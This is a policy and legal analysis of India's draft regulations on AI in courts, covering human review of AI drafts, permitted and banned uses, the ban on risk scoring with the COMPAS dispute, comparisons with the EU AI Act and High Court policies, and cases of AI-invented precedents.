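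Human review may also make a decision look fairer, whether or not it makes the decision more accurate. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions by a human, an algorithm, or a human reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. People tend to see machine adjudication as less fair, and the experiments indicate that leaving the final decision to a human can close at least some of the gap. This makes Mishra and colleagues' worry about legitimacy more serious, because the presence of a reviewer may reassure litigants who do not know whether that reviewer ever rejects a recommendation.

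### The case for taking the advice

Defenders of AI assistance can reply that judges make many errors without it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied the precedent correctly. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges but not the model. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up based on a different experiment, found that a language model reached the legally correct outcome in every case, compared with 52% for judges. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable.

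Studies of risk prediction also offer some support. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation in which following an algorithm's release recommendations could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. In one laboratory study they cite, people who received an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. If the same is true in court, human review sometimes makes predictions less accurate.

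These results do not transfer easily to bail. The simulated appeals were self-contained legal problems with a correct answer known to the researchers, whereas a bail decision often depends on disputed facts and a guess about what the accused will do. In the Wisconsin data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing the judge with a large language model made the classification of arrested people worse. Requiring judges to evaluate AI advice independently, as the draft does, can therefore lead to worse decisions when the advice is good, but there is little evidence yet that judges would make better bail decisions by deferring to it.

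The more promising reply is that courts can organise the work so that errors are easier to find. JudgeGPT's answers have footnotes that link to the supporting passage in the judgment or statute. The targeted training in Pakistan also moved judges towards summarising and improving text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to verify. Judges with that training used the tool far more than those who had only the general course.

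The form of the assistance also matters. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI summaries, AI highlighting, both or neither. Highlighting alone cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone made no difference. Highlighting also leaves the full text in front of the reader, who can notice a passage the software missed. It therefore seems a better starting point for bail files than a one-page summary, although results from students reading civil complaints may not carry over to judges with heavy caseloads.

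Courts can also use software to examine the parties' claims more closely. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) proposes a tool to help human experts review debt collection cases in a California court. A court gives a default judgment when the defendant does not respond, so no opposing lawyer is there to point out a weak claim. The researchers believe the tool could significantly reduce unjust outcomes, but they have not yet shown this.

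Courts could also control when judges see a machine's draft, since wrong advice tends to do more damage when a person sees it before forming a view. A court could require judges to note a provisional decision and their main reasons before opening the draft. This would take a minute or two per case and leave a record of the judge's independent view. The committee could add this step to the heightened safeguards in regulation 12, at least for cases about personal liberty.

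### A bail order signed with light edits

Suppose a district judge has forty bail applications listed for one day. For one of them, an AI tool summarizes a 200-page file in one page. The judge reads the summary, hears ten minutes of argument, asks the tool for a draft order, changes a few phrases and signs an order refusing bail.

A court may use an AI tool to summarise documents once it has approved the tool. That approval does not cover writing the order, because regulation 19 does not list the drafting of judicial orders and regulation 11 limits a tool to its approved purposes. This section assumes that the High Court has approved both uses.

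The order complies with regulation 4(3) because the judge exercised the authority to make it. Compliance with regulation 20(1)(b) depends on the hearing. Without it, everything the judge knew about the case would have come from the tool, and the order would rest solely on AI-generated information. Ten minutes of argument provide another source. A judge who relied on the summary and held no hearing would therefore break the rule, but one who half-listened to the lawyers probably would not.

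Whether the judge made the "independent judicial evaluation" that regulation 20(1)(c) requires depends largely on what the judge told the tool to do. If the judge told it to refuse bail because the accused had threatened a witness, the judge had already evaluated the application and used the software much like a typist. If the judge simply asked for an order on the application, the result came from the software, and the light edits are the only sign of evaluation. Mehmood and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of request in their logs, but the draft does not. The committee could adopt the distinction, and courts could enforce it by recording the instructions.

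Regulation 12 calls for heightened safeguards here because the accused's liberty is at stake. The only safeguard it makes concrete is Human-in-the-Loop, and the judge will say that reading and editing the draft satisfied it. The opening words of regulation 19(1) subject every listed use to supervision and verification by nominated officers. Mishra and colleagues overlook this when they object that regulation 19(1)(d), on research and summaries, has no oversight condition of its own, unlike the clause on chatbots for litigants. They are right, though, that the draft rules set no standard or deadline for this oversight.

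An appeal court would struggle to tell what kind of evaluation took place. The reasons in a written order used to be fairly good evidence that a judge had thought about the case, because somebody had to work them out. A language model can write fluent reasons for granting bail or for refusing it from the same file. An appeal court can still overturn a badly reasoned order, but sound reasons no longer show that the judge reasoned independently.

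Mishra and colleagues propose that courts tell litigants that the judge consulted AI, what kind of output it gave, and whether the judge followed it. Judges would not have to justify departing from the output, and the judgment's validity would still depend on its own reasoning. The accused's lawyer would then at least know to compare the order with the file. But the proposal relies on judges' own accounts, and a judge with forty applications to decide could report "followed after consideration" every time.

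The best-known Indian example is less troubling. In March 2023, Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court refused bail to a man accused of taking part in a fatal assault. He asked ChatGPT about the law on bail where the attackers had acted with cruelty, and quoted its answer in the order. He added that he meant the reference only to give a broader picture of bail law, not to express a view on the merits. The question was general, readers of the order could see the answer, and the judge gave his own reasons for refusing bail.

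Even so, a breach would be easier to establish in the 2023 order than in the one with light edits. Regulation 19 requires written approval in advance, so a judge who put even one question to an unapproved chatbot would break the rules, despite quoting it openly. The judge with forty applications used only approved software, so any breach would depend on how much thought that judge gave the decision. Justice Chitkara now sits on the committee that wrote the draft, and his own High Court issued the April 2026 circular against chatbots.

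### UNESCO's guidelines and judicial conscience

UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals*, published in December 2025, set out fifteen voluntary principles, including one on human oversight and decision-making. Like the Indian draft, they treat AI as an aid to judges, not a replacement. The draft is stricter in form, because its prohibitions would be absolute wherever a Chief Justice brought them into force.

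UNESCO gives more prominence to what the user knows. It has a separate principle, on awareness and informed use, that people in courts should understand a tool's capabilities and limits. That understanding affects whether a reviewer can detect errors, and the Pakistani results suggest that training changes how judges use a chatbot. The nearest equivalent in the draft is regulation 49, which requires training on bias, hallucination and technical errors. But the draft does not require judges to complete that training before acting as the human in the loop, so a judge could review AI output for months before attending a course.

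At a meeting on 26 August 2026 with Ulrich Herrmann, a presiding judge of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, Chief Justice Surya Kant said that AI "may augment judicial reasoning, but it cannot substitute judicial conscience" (The New Indian Express' *AI can augment reasoning but cannot substitute judicial conscience* (2026)). He was more restrictive on 1 October, when he told a congress of Asian constitutional courts in Samarkand that AI may help with research and the running of the courts but can never take the place of a judge's acumen or decisions (webindia123's *AI can assist courts, but cannot replace judges* (2026)). Helping with reasoning is closer to making the decision than helping with research is, and the hard cases under regulation 20(1)(c) fall between the two.

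It is not obvious what conscience adds to the legal test. If it includes sympathy for a party, Posner and Saran would count some of its effects as mistakes, because sympathy was legally irrelevant in their war crimes appeal. Indian bail law, by contrast, allows a court to consider that an accused person is sick or infirm. But if the one-page summary left out the prison doctor's note, the judge could read the draft order carefully and still not learn of this reason to consider release.

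## Which uses are allowed and which are forbidden

Regulation 19 of the Supreme Court of India's draft lists eleven groups of permitted AI uses, from scheduling hearings to anonymising judgments, and regulation 20 lists nine prohibitions. The Appropriate Authority decides on uses that are on neither list. This authority is either the proposed Apex Body at the Supreme Court or the AI Committee of a High Court, tribunal or commission.

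### Permitted uses and their conditions

Courts need the Appropriate Authority's prior written approval even for uses on the permitted list. Regulation 19(1) sets this requirement, along with supervision and verification by nominated officers. Regulation 19(2) requires prior written approval for unlisted uses too. The practical difference is small. The authority must record its reasons for approving an unlisted use, but for a listed use it must give written reasons only if it refuses. A High Court could therefore approve software that drafts judicial orders, which regulation 19 does not mention, as long as it explained why and stayed within the prohibitions.

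Case management and office work form the largest group. It covers checking new filings for defects, preparing the daily cause list (the cases due for hearing), scheduling, "docket prioritisation", record-keeping, standard notices and summonses, and analysing backlogs and court performance. Regulation 19 attaches no further condition to these uses. Regulation 8(3) also relaxes the general verification requirement, so nobody has to check the individual outputs of a purely administrative tool once the AI Secretariat has certified it as reliable. That is sensible for summonses, since a clerk who had to recheck every one would save little time.

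Transcription has the strictest condition. A Designated Officer, whom the authority nominates to take responsibility for the tool, must review the transcript and certify its accuracy. A human must verify that a translation is accurate and faithful to the original, but the draft does not require that person to know both languages well. Legal research, citation checking and document summaries have no conditions beyond the general ones.

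Chatbots that explain court services and procedure to litigants need "human oversight of their functioning". This seems to require somebody to monitor the chatbot's performance, but not to check each answer before the litigant sees it. A litigant who filed an appeal late because the chatbot gave the wrong deadline would have to ask the court to excuse the delay.

The accessibility group includes text-to-speech, speech-to-text, Braille translation and visual aids for people with disabilities "or language barriers". The draft attaches no separate condition to this group, although it uses some of the same technology as transcription and translation. Live captions for a deaf litigant clearly belong here. Using captions to put questions to a deaf witness is a harder case, because a mistake in the captions could change the testimony without appearing in the certified transcript.

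Courts may also use AI to check documents for fraud in administrative processes, provided that a human reviews every output before anyone acts on it. The draft rules do not require this review when courts use AI to anonymise judgments for publication. This is surprising, because Indian law makes it an offence to publish the identity of a rape victim, and a missed name cannot be withdrawn once the judgment is online. The committee could extend the review requirement to anonymisation.

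Writing on behalf of the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, Reddy (2026) points out in *Comments on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* that several of these uses depend on generative AI. He argues that no other method can produce fluent translations or summaries at scale, and that checking every line of a routine notice would cost too much. He proposes full verification where the output affects rights, evidence or legal reasoning, and lighter checks for low-stakes communication. Regulation 8(3) already does some of this for administrative tools, but the same clause of regulation 19 still covers both a translated hearing notice and a translated confession.

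### Nine prohibitions and the word "absolute"

Regulation 20 calls its prohibitions "absolute and non-derogable" and states that no authority may relax or modify them, but several contain exceptions.

| Clause | What it prohibits | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Training, testing or refining AI on personal data | The Appropriate Authority may approve it, subject to data protection law |
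| (b) | Reaching a judicial outcome by algorithm alone, or solely on AI-generated material | "Alone" and "solely" |
| (c) | Adjudication or sentencing by AI without a human in the loop | The condition itself |
| (d) | Risk Scoring for any purpose | None |
| (e) | Undisclosed, opaque or unexplainable AI | Applies only where it may materially affect a party's rights or liberty |
| (f) | Predicting or profiling the future conduct of parties, accused persons, witnesses or lawyers | None |
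| (g) | Surveillance or continuous monitoring of people in or connected with courts | A law may specifically authorise it |
| (h) | Submitting AI output as independent evidence without disclosure | Disclosure |
| (i) | Uses that may compromise confidential deliberations or judicial independence | None, though "compromise" is open to interpretation |

"Absolute" makes sense here only as a limit on who can waive a prohibition. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, interprets it this way in its analysis of the draft, which emphasises that neither the Apex Body nor a Chief Justice could relax any of the nine prohibitions. The prohibited activity can still take place in some cases. Under clause (a), the authority that may not relax the prohibition can approve the training, so "absolute" adds little except that data protection law still applies. Clause (a) is in effect a data protection rule, and clause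 (h) is a disclosure rule. Only clauses (d), (f) and (i) forbid something without an exception, and the committee could amend even those when it reviews the regulations under regulation 57.

Clause (g) does not specify what sort of law can authorise surveillance. If a High Court's own rules are enough, a court that wants to monitor people could authorise itself to do so. It is also unclear how the clause fits with regulation 19(1)(j), which allows AI to assess court performance. Software that counts how many cases each judge finishes every week comes close to "continuous monitoring of judicial officers", even if the court calls it backlog management. The committee could avoid the conflict by limiting performance tools to figures for a whole court.

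Clause (e) may be the widest prohibition. The draft defines an explainable system as one that can give an account of the reasoning, factors and process behind a particular output, in terms that a litigant without technical knowledge can understand. A language model can write such an account, but nobody can be sure that it describes how the model produced the answer. Speech recognition is also hard to explain, because an engineer can measure how often a program gets words wrong but usually cannot explain why it missed a particular "not".

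Read strictly, clause (e) would therefore ban most modern transcription, translation and research tools in any case where they might affect somebody's rights, which is nearly every case, but Regulation 19 permits these tools. Regulation 7(3) is also milder than clause (e). It subjects opaque systems to "heightened scrutiny" and has courts restrict them in high-risk uses, but does not ban them. A workable version of clause (e) would depend on whether a human can check the output against a source, such as a recording or the original judgment. A risk score would fail that test, because no source shows whether someone was really 70% likely to abscond.

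Clause (f) is also broader than its likely purpose requires. A scheduling program works better if it can estimate how long a lawyer will argue or whether a witness will appear, since the court can then fill any free time with another case. Both estimates predict a person's conduct in a court process. Courts could instead use averages for each type of case, which would be less precise but would not profile anybody.

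A breach of any of the nine prohibitions goes to the AI Secretariat and then to the AI Committee. The Committee must inquire into the breach and order remedial measures, which may include suspending the system. Regulation 21 does not provide for discipline against the person responsible.

### Risk Scoring and the COMPAS dispute

Risk Scoring means using AI to give a person a score or category for the probability of future behaviour, such as committing an offence or failing to appear in court. Clause (d) bans its use to assess flight risk, reoffending, bail eligibility and the credibility of parties or witnesses. Credibility does not fit the definition, because judging whether a witness is telling the truth does not involve predicting behaviour. The committee evidently wanted to keep AI lie detectors out of court, so it should ban them by name.

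The draft does not give reasons for the ban. IndiaLaw's *India’s Supreme Court Proposes Comprehensive Framework to Govern Artificial Intelligence in Courts* calls it an "unambiguous rejection" of predictive algorithms in bail and sentencing. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026) connects the ban to COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

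The news organisation ProPublica made COMPAS famous with *Machine Bias* (2016). Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS's mistakes tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants as low risk, compared with 47.7% of white defendants.

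Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given rating meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sets of figures are correct. They conflict because 51% of the Black defendants in the data faced new charges, compared with 39% of the white defendants. Suppose a tool rates two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people in group A and 400 in group B will reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 70% of future offenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In group A, it flags 583 people, including 233 of the 500 who would not reoffend (47%). In group B, it flags 467 people, including 187 of the 600 who would not reoffend (31%).

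Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in 2017 that this is a matter of arithmetic. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *V* the share of flagged people who do, and *M* the share of future offenders whom the tool misses, then:

false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × (1 − *M*)

When *p* differs between two groups, an imperfect tool cannot have the same *V*, *M* and false alarm rate in both. Better software would reduce the errors, but someone would still have to choose between these kinds of fairness. A commercial supplier is poorly suited to make that choice.

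COMPAS was not especially accurate either. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that it was right about 65% of the time. Groups of online volunteers who read a short description of each defendant were right about 67% of the time, and a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did as well as the volunteers. Defendants also could not see how COMPAS weighed its inputs, because Northpointe treated this as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court still let judges consider the scores at sentencing, as long as the scores came with written warnings about their limits and did not determine the sentence.

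India has its own reasons for caution. Rearrest figures reflect policing as well as crime. A colonial law of 1871 labelled whole communities hereditary criminals. Parliament repealed it after independence, but police have continued to suspect these communities, and the Supreme Court addressed the resulting discrimination in prisons in 2024. A model trained on arrest records could reproduce that bias through a person's address or surname, even if its designers removed caste from the data.

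### The case for structured scores

Under the ban, Indian judges deciding bail must still predict whether an accused person will flee, threaten witnesses or commit another offence. They do this without a score, and often without recording how probable they think it is. Defenders of structured scores argue that a formula at least applies the same weights to everyone and lets researchers measure its errors by caste, sex or district. ProPublica could not have made its comparison so easily from individual judges' unrecorded hunches.

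The evidence on outcomes is mixed. The simulation that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe projected large gains, but the Wisconsin bail trial found no improvement in judges' accuracy. Indian courts would also need reliable data on who absconds or reoffends after release, and a way to estimate what the people they kept in jail would have done if released, neither of which an imported American tool would provide.

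A complete ban is therefore reasonable for now where the score would reach a judge, but it is harder to justify for research. Clause (d) covers Risk Scoring "for any purpose in Court processes", and the draft defines a court process to include any activity related to a court's functions. A High Court that scored past cases to find out whether its judges were jailing low-risk people would probably break the rule, even if no judge in a live case ever saw the results. The committee could exempt retrospective studies on anonymised records. The ban would also not stop a judge from using a paper version of the same scale, because adding up points on a printed form does not involve an AI System.

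### High risk in Europe, forbidden in India

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates AI in courts instead of banning it. It classes a system as high-risk if a judicial authority uses it to help research and interpret facts and law, or to help apply the law to a particular case. Suppliers of such a system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, keep logs and design it so that a human can oversee it. Systems used only for ancillary tasks, such as anonymising judgments or office administration, fall outside this class.

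Supreme Court Observer contrasts this with India's outright prohibitions, but the EU also bans some uses outright. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. A COMPAS-style score that a judge considered alongside the evidence could therefore be lawful in the EU as a high-risk system, but would be unlawful in an Indian court that had adopted the draft.

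The two parts of the Act also start on different dates. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for the high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses of this kind.

One clear advantage of the European approach is that the duties grow with the risk. *Comments on the draft ‘Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence’* (2026), by the civil liberties organisation SFLC.in, criticises the Indian draft for having no risk-based classification. Regulation 12 calls for safeguards in proportion to the risk but leaves each authority to decide which tools are risky, so two High Courts could reach opposite conclusions about the same program. India's approach has the advantage of simplicity, at least for Risk Scoring, because a trial judge can apply a ban without reading a technical file.

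### A presumption in favour of adoption

Outside the prohibitions, the draft encourages courts to use AI. Regulation 16 requires every court to "actively seek opportunities" to use tools that demonstrably improve access to justice, reduce delay or make administration more efficient. It sets a presumption in favour of responsible adoption "unless proved otherwise". A court that restricts or refuses a tool must record its reasons and limit the restriction to what its concern requires. Regulation 17, "Innovation over Restraint", favours active adoption over restraint when other things are equal.

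The burden of proof is less one-sided than these phrases suggest. Because of the word "demonstrably", whoever proposes a tool must show a benefit before an objector has to justify refusing it. Regulation 17 is a tie-breaker, and real ties will be rare because a tool that saves time usually introduces some new kind of error. Still, a busy registrar may find it easier to approve a tool, since a refusal requires written reasons and the supplier's brochure already offers many reasons to approve.

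Reddy welcomes the presumption because failing to adopt useful tools also harms courts that have a large backlog and limited administrative capacity. Mondaq treats the same lack of resources as a reason for concern. Both points are fair, but they apply to different tasks. A court short of staff gains most from automatic summonses, which need little checking, and is least able to supervise an AI research assistant properly.

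The High Courts that wrote AI policies before the draft appeared were cautious. Kerala's policy came first, in July 2025, and advised the district judiciary to "exercise extreme caution", according to Onmanorama's *Kerala HC bars district judiciary from using AI in decision-making, legal reasoning* (2025). Gujarat's followed on 4 April 2026, and two days later the Punjab and Haryana High Court sent district judges a letter against using chatbots.

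| | Kerala | Gujarat | Punjab and Haryana | Draft Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments and orders | No AI for any finding, relief, order or judgment | No AI for reasoning, bail, sentencing or substantive drafting | No AI for writing judgments | AI may advise, but the judge decides |
| Legal research | Approved tools, with all citations verified | Allowed if checked against approved law reports | No AI | Allowed with approval |
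| Translation | A qualified translator or judge verifies it | A qualified translator or competent judge verifies it | Not mentioned | A human verifies it |
| Scheduling | Approved tools under constant human supervision | Anonymised metadata only | Not mentioned | Allowed with approval |

Kerala's ten guidelines, reproduced in Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*, also require courts to record every use of AI, including the tool and how a human verified the result. The draft's AI Register would list systems, not individual uses, so an appeal court in Kerala would have more information about how AI was used in a case. The main gap in Kerala's policy is that it doesn't cover the High Court that issued it, though it covers trial judges, their staff and even interns (SpicyIP, *Bench and Bot*, 2025). The draft would cover High Court judges as well.

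Violating Gujarat's policy has more severe consequences. Staff and judicial officers can face disciplinary proceedings for misconduct, according to *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* (Prasad, 2026). The policy bars AI from any aspect of a decision, "directly or indirectly", but allows it to extract the binding principle from a precedent, help interpret statutes and outline a judgment. Such an outline seems to contribute to the decision at least indirectly. The policy tries to solve this by requiring the judge to rewrite the outline and supply all the substantive reasoning, but this raises the same problem as the draft rules, which is how to tell real review from light editing.

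The Kerala and Gujarat policies both allow some uses of AI. Justice Sunita Agarwal of the Gujarat High Court later described AI as an aid to the judiciary and called e-filing and case management the natural place to start, according to LiveLaw. The two policies differ from the draft mainly on judicial work. Both prohibit AI from influencing bail decisions, whereas the draft lets it advise on them if it does not score the accused.

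The Supreme Court's draft is much better described as permitting some uses of AI than as banning it. It lists eleven permitted uses, and regulation 16 would require a court that refused AI to explain why in writing. Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* emphasised permission in its headline, but some coverage presented the draft as a ban. The web address of a report by The Wire calls it a complete ban on AI use, although the article itself describes a complete ban on using AI "to decide judicial outcomes" and lists the permitted uses.

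### Ranking urgent bail applications

The draft rules permit the use of AI to prioritise cases and attach no specific condition to it, apparently because the order in which cases are heard does not determine their outcome. But the order matters a great deal to someone waiting in jail.

Suppose a district's main criminal court hears 20 bail applications a day, receives 20 new ones and has 40 waiting. If it hears them in order of filing, each applicant waits two days. The court then adopts software that marks 15 of each day's new applications as urgent and moves them to the front. Those 15 applicants get a hearing almost immediately. The other five join a queue of 40 for the five remaining daily slots, and wait about eight days. The software shifts time in jail from some applicants to others, but the average wait is still two days because the court hears no more applications than before.

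That may be right if some of the 15 are seriously ill. But no judge weighed one prisoner's wait against another's, and there is no order to appeal. The draft classes listing as an administrative function, so the AI Secretariat could certify the tool as reliable and spare staff from checking each day's ranking. However, six more days in jail should trigger regulation 12's heightened safeguards for personal liberty, and these should override an exemption meant for routine paperwork. The fast-track approval for administrative tools in regulation 34(4) would not be available either, because the ranking needs the parties' personal data.

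Whether the ranking is lawful depends on what it measures. Software that put people first because they were unlikely to abscond would be doing Risk Scoring, which clause (d) bans. Ranking people by age, illness, pregnancy or days already spent in custody would not be Risk Scoring, because these are facts about the present.

Ranking bail applications by the probability that the judge will grant them would reduce time in jail the most, because an applicant who will lose stays in jail whether the hearing is today or next week. Regulation 16 bans outcome prediction, which rules out this ranking. Some applicants would therefore stay in jail longer, but there is a good reason to accept the ban. A judge who knew how the list worked would see that the twentieth application was one the software had rated unlikely to succeed, and might give it less attention.

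A simple date calculation from prison records would provide part of the benefit, with no prediction and arguably no AI. Indian criminal procedure entitles many prisoners awaiting trial to release once they have served half of the maximum sentence for the alleged offence, or a third if it is their first, and the calculation would identify them. Gujarat's policy would let software use objective, anonymised metadata such as the type of case. This would exclude irrelevant personal details, but it could also exclude an illness that makes an application urgent.

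Another difficulty is the source of the software's facts. Eklavya Dwivedi, an advocate entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court, told Supreme Court Observer that an AI tool could examine only what the pleadings contain, and that lawyers write those to suit their clients. He suggests that courts may have to impose costs for inaccurate pleadings to deter parties from trying to manipulate the software's scrutiny. Costs would deter false claims of urgency, but they would not help a prisoner whose overworked legal aid lawyer failed to mention that the case was urgent. Prison and medical records would be a fairer source of facts in both situations.

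Courts could also limit how long an application can stay low on the list. In *Satender Kumar Antil* (2022), the Supreme Court said that courts should ordinarily decide regular bail applications within two weeks. If every application moved to the front after, say, five days, the software could still prioritise urgent cases without leaving anyone at the bottom indefinitely.

The draft permits AI in cause lists and "judicial resource allocation" but does not mention the Chief Justices' power to decide which judges hear which cases. The Chief Justice of India holds this power in the Supreme Court as "Master of the Roster", and the Chief Justice of each High Court has the same role there. The Supreme Court confirmed its own Chief Justice's power in *Shanti Bhushan* in 2018. Earlier that year, four of its most senior judges had complained at a press conference that the Chief Justice was assigning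 important cases selectively.

A program could prepare case lists under the Chief Justice's directions, as registry staff already do, without conflicting with the Chief Justice's authority over listing. Dwivedi argues that AI could also make allocation more transparent by applying uniform criteria in place of what he calls a "unilateral and unchecked power". When asked about the greatest danger of using AI in listing, he said he foresaw none.

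Whether Dwivedi's optimism is justified depends on who controls the settings. If the Chief Justice decides in private how much weight to give custody, case type or public importance, the same discretion remains, hidden by a list that looks neutral. Regulation 7(2) requires only that a system's logic can be explained to the public "where appropriate". To provide the transparency Dwivedi hopes for, a court would have to publish the ranking criteria and record each override of the list, with the reason.

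## Accuracy, invented precedents and who answers for errors

The Supreme Court of India's draft would permit the use of AI for legal research, which has caused Indian courts their worst embarrassments with the technology. In several recent cases, a judge, a lawyer or a litigant relied on a precedent that did not exist. In response, the committee proposes a duty to verify AI output and a rule that nobody can escape responsibility by blaming the tool.

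### Invented precedents in Indian courts

The best documented case began with a property dispute in Vijayawada, in Andhra Pradesh. The trial court had appointed an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a property and reports on it, and the defendants asked the court to strike out the report. On 19 August 2025 the judge refused, citing four precedents. The defendants' lawyer could not find any of the four by citation or party name, and challenged the order in the High Court.

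The High Court asked the trial judge to explain. According to Justice Tilhari's summary in *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*, she replied that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed the four citations it displayed were genuine. She searched for them in law journals and official databases only after the High Court's query, and found none of them. One citation bore the year 1071, perhaps a slip for 1971, so a careful reading of the order alone might have raised a doubt. The High Court accepted that she had acted in good faith, warned trial courts to be careful, and upheld her order in January 2026.

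The defendants then went to the Supreme Court, where Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe took a much harsher view. In their order of 27 February in *Gummadi Usha Rani versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), they declared that basing a decision on fake judgments is "not an error in the decision making" but misconduct. They temporarily barred the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report. They also called on the government's two most senior law officers and the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, to respond, and appointed a senior lawyer, Shyam Divan, to assist the Court. Justice Narasimha's committee published the Draft Regulations three months later, so this case probably influenced them more than any other.

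The same two judges of the Supreme Court of India decided a second case, *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), on 2 July, a month after the draft appeared. The bank had asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed a loan. The tribunal agreed in August 2024 and cited six authorities. The appellate tribunal repeated all six when it dismissed an appeal in September 2025. In the Supreme Court, the lawyer for a suspended director of the company pointed out that the authorities were fake, and the judges checked each one.

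The judges found that three of the six judgments did not exist. The other three were real but did not contain the paragraphs that the tribunal attributed to them, and the tribunal had also misnamed one. Supreme Court Observer describes all six as "hallucinated". The bank stated in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited any of these judgments and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The Supreme Court set aside both decisions and sent the bank's application back to the tribunal.

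In the Bombay High Court, the person at fault was a litigant, Mohammed Yasin, a film producer who represented his company without a lawyer in a dispute over a flat. He relied on a case called *Jyoti w/o Dinesh Tulsiani vs Elegant Associates* but supplied neither a citation nor a copy. *Bombay High Court Pulls Litigant For 'Dumping' On It Unverified, AI-Generated Submissions* (Benwal, 2026) reports that Justice Milind Sathaye and his clerks searched for the case and could not find it. The judge inferred that Yasin had used ChatGPT or something similar from the missing case and from "give-away features" such as green tick marks and repetition. On 7 January 2026 he ordered Yasin to pay 50,000 rupees to the court employees' medical fund. Bar and Bench reports that repeated adjournments were another reason for the penalty.

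Yasin's company appealed, and its director told the Supreme Court of India that he had never cited the case. In *Heart and Soul Entertainment Ltd. versus Deepak S/o Shivkumar Bahry* (2026), the judges chose not to decide whether that was true. They removed the High Court's criticism of him "as a matter of indulgence", but added that the menace was "rampant in all Courts". The judges did not mention the costs in their order.

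In February 2026 a Supreme Court bench of Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justices B.V. Nagarathna and Joymalya Bagchi called the use of AI to draft petitions "absolutely uncalled for", as Supreme Court Observer reports, and noted that colleagues had also found non-existent precedents in petitions. The committee's draft rules would instead let lawyers use AI to draft a petition as long as they declared it. In October, after the draft appeared, the Court criticised an "undesirable incident" in which a compilation of cases filed for the appellants allegedly contained AI-generated judgments, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party* (2026).

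These cases do not show how common the problem is, because a false citation is discovered only if somebody looks it up. In both the Vijayawada and Mumbai cases, a lawyer for the losing side checked. A defendant with no lawyer might never have noticed. It is also hard to establish that a mistake came from AI. In the Delhi High Court's *RFA(COMM) 284/2026* (2026), a commercial appeal, the judges could not yet say whether a district judge had used AI software or had properly reviewed the result.

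The draft's incident database could eventually provide a partial count of AI errors. Regulation 39(3) requires the officer who supervises a court's AI tool to immediately report any error with potential legal consequences. But a judge who privately consults a chatbot has no supervising officer, and the regulation does not require anyone to report a lawyer's invented case. A count based on these reports would therefore omit mistakes like those that have embarrassed the courts.

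### Whether the decision survives

The draft has no rule on what happens to a judgment that cites an invented precedent. The two courts that considered the Vijayawada order gave different answers.

Justice Tilhari focused on whether the trial judge had got the law right. The false citations were not a reason to set aside her order if she had applied the correct principles correctly, but they were if she had applied a wrong principle because the AI tool invented support for it. Appeal courts usually treat a judge's other mistakes in much the same way.

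Justices Narasimha and Aradhe rejected that approach in July. They held that a decision based on such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the material affected the outcome directly or indirectly. A higher court must set the decision aside even if only "an iota" of fake material entered the process. This is a Supreme Court judgment, so it already binds every other court in India, whatever happens to the Draft Regulations.

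The stricter rule gives judges a strong reason to check citations. It also spares an appeal court from guessing how much an invented case influenced the judge, which even the judge may not know. But the parties may have to argue their case again. The bank in Mumbai won in August 2024 and had to do so almost two years later, because of citations that it said its lawyers never supplied. The Supreme Court asked the tribunal to decide within two weeks if possible, which limits the delay in that case, but such a deadline would be difficult to meet in a long trial.

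The rule would be harder to defend in criminal cases. Suppose a judge acquits a man after a two-year trial, and the judgment cites thirty real precedents and an invented one on a minor point about costs. The July judgment, read literally, would make the acquittal void, and the man would have to wait for a new decision on charges that the evidence did not support. The same wording would give every losing party a reason to search a long judgment for one bad citation.

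An appeal court could avoid much of this harm by setting aside the decision that relied on invented precedents and then deciding the case itself from the existing record. The original judgment would still have no authority. This would work best where the parties agree on the facts, and less well where the outcome depends on which witness to believe.

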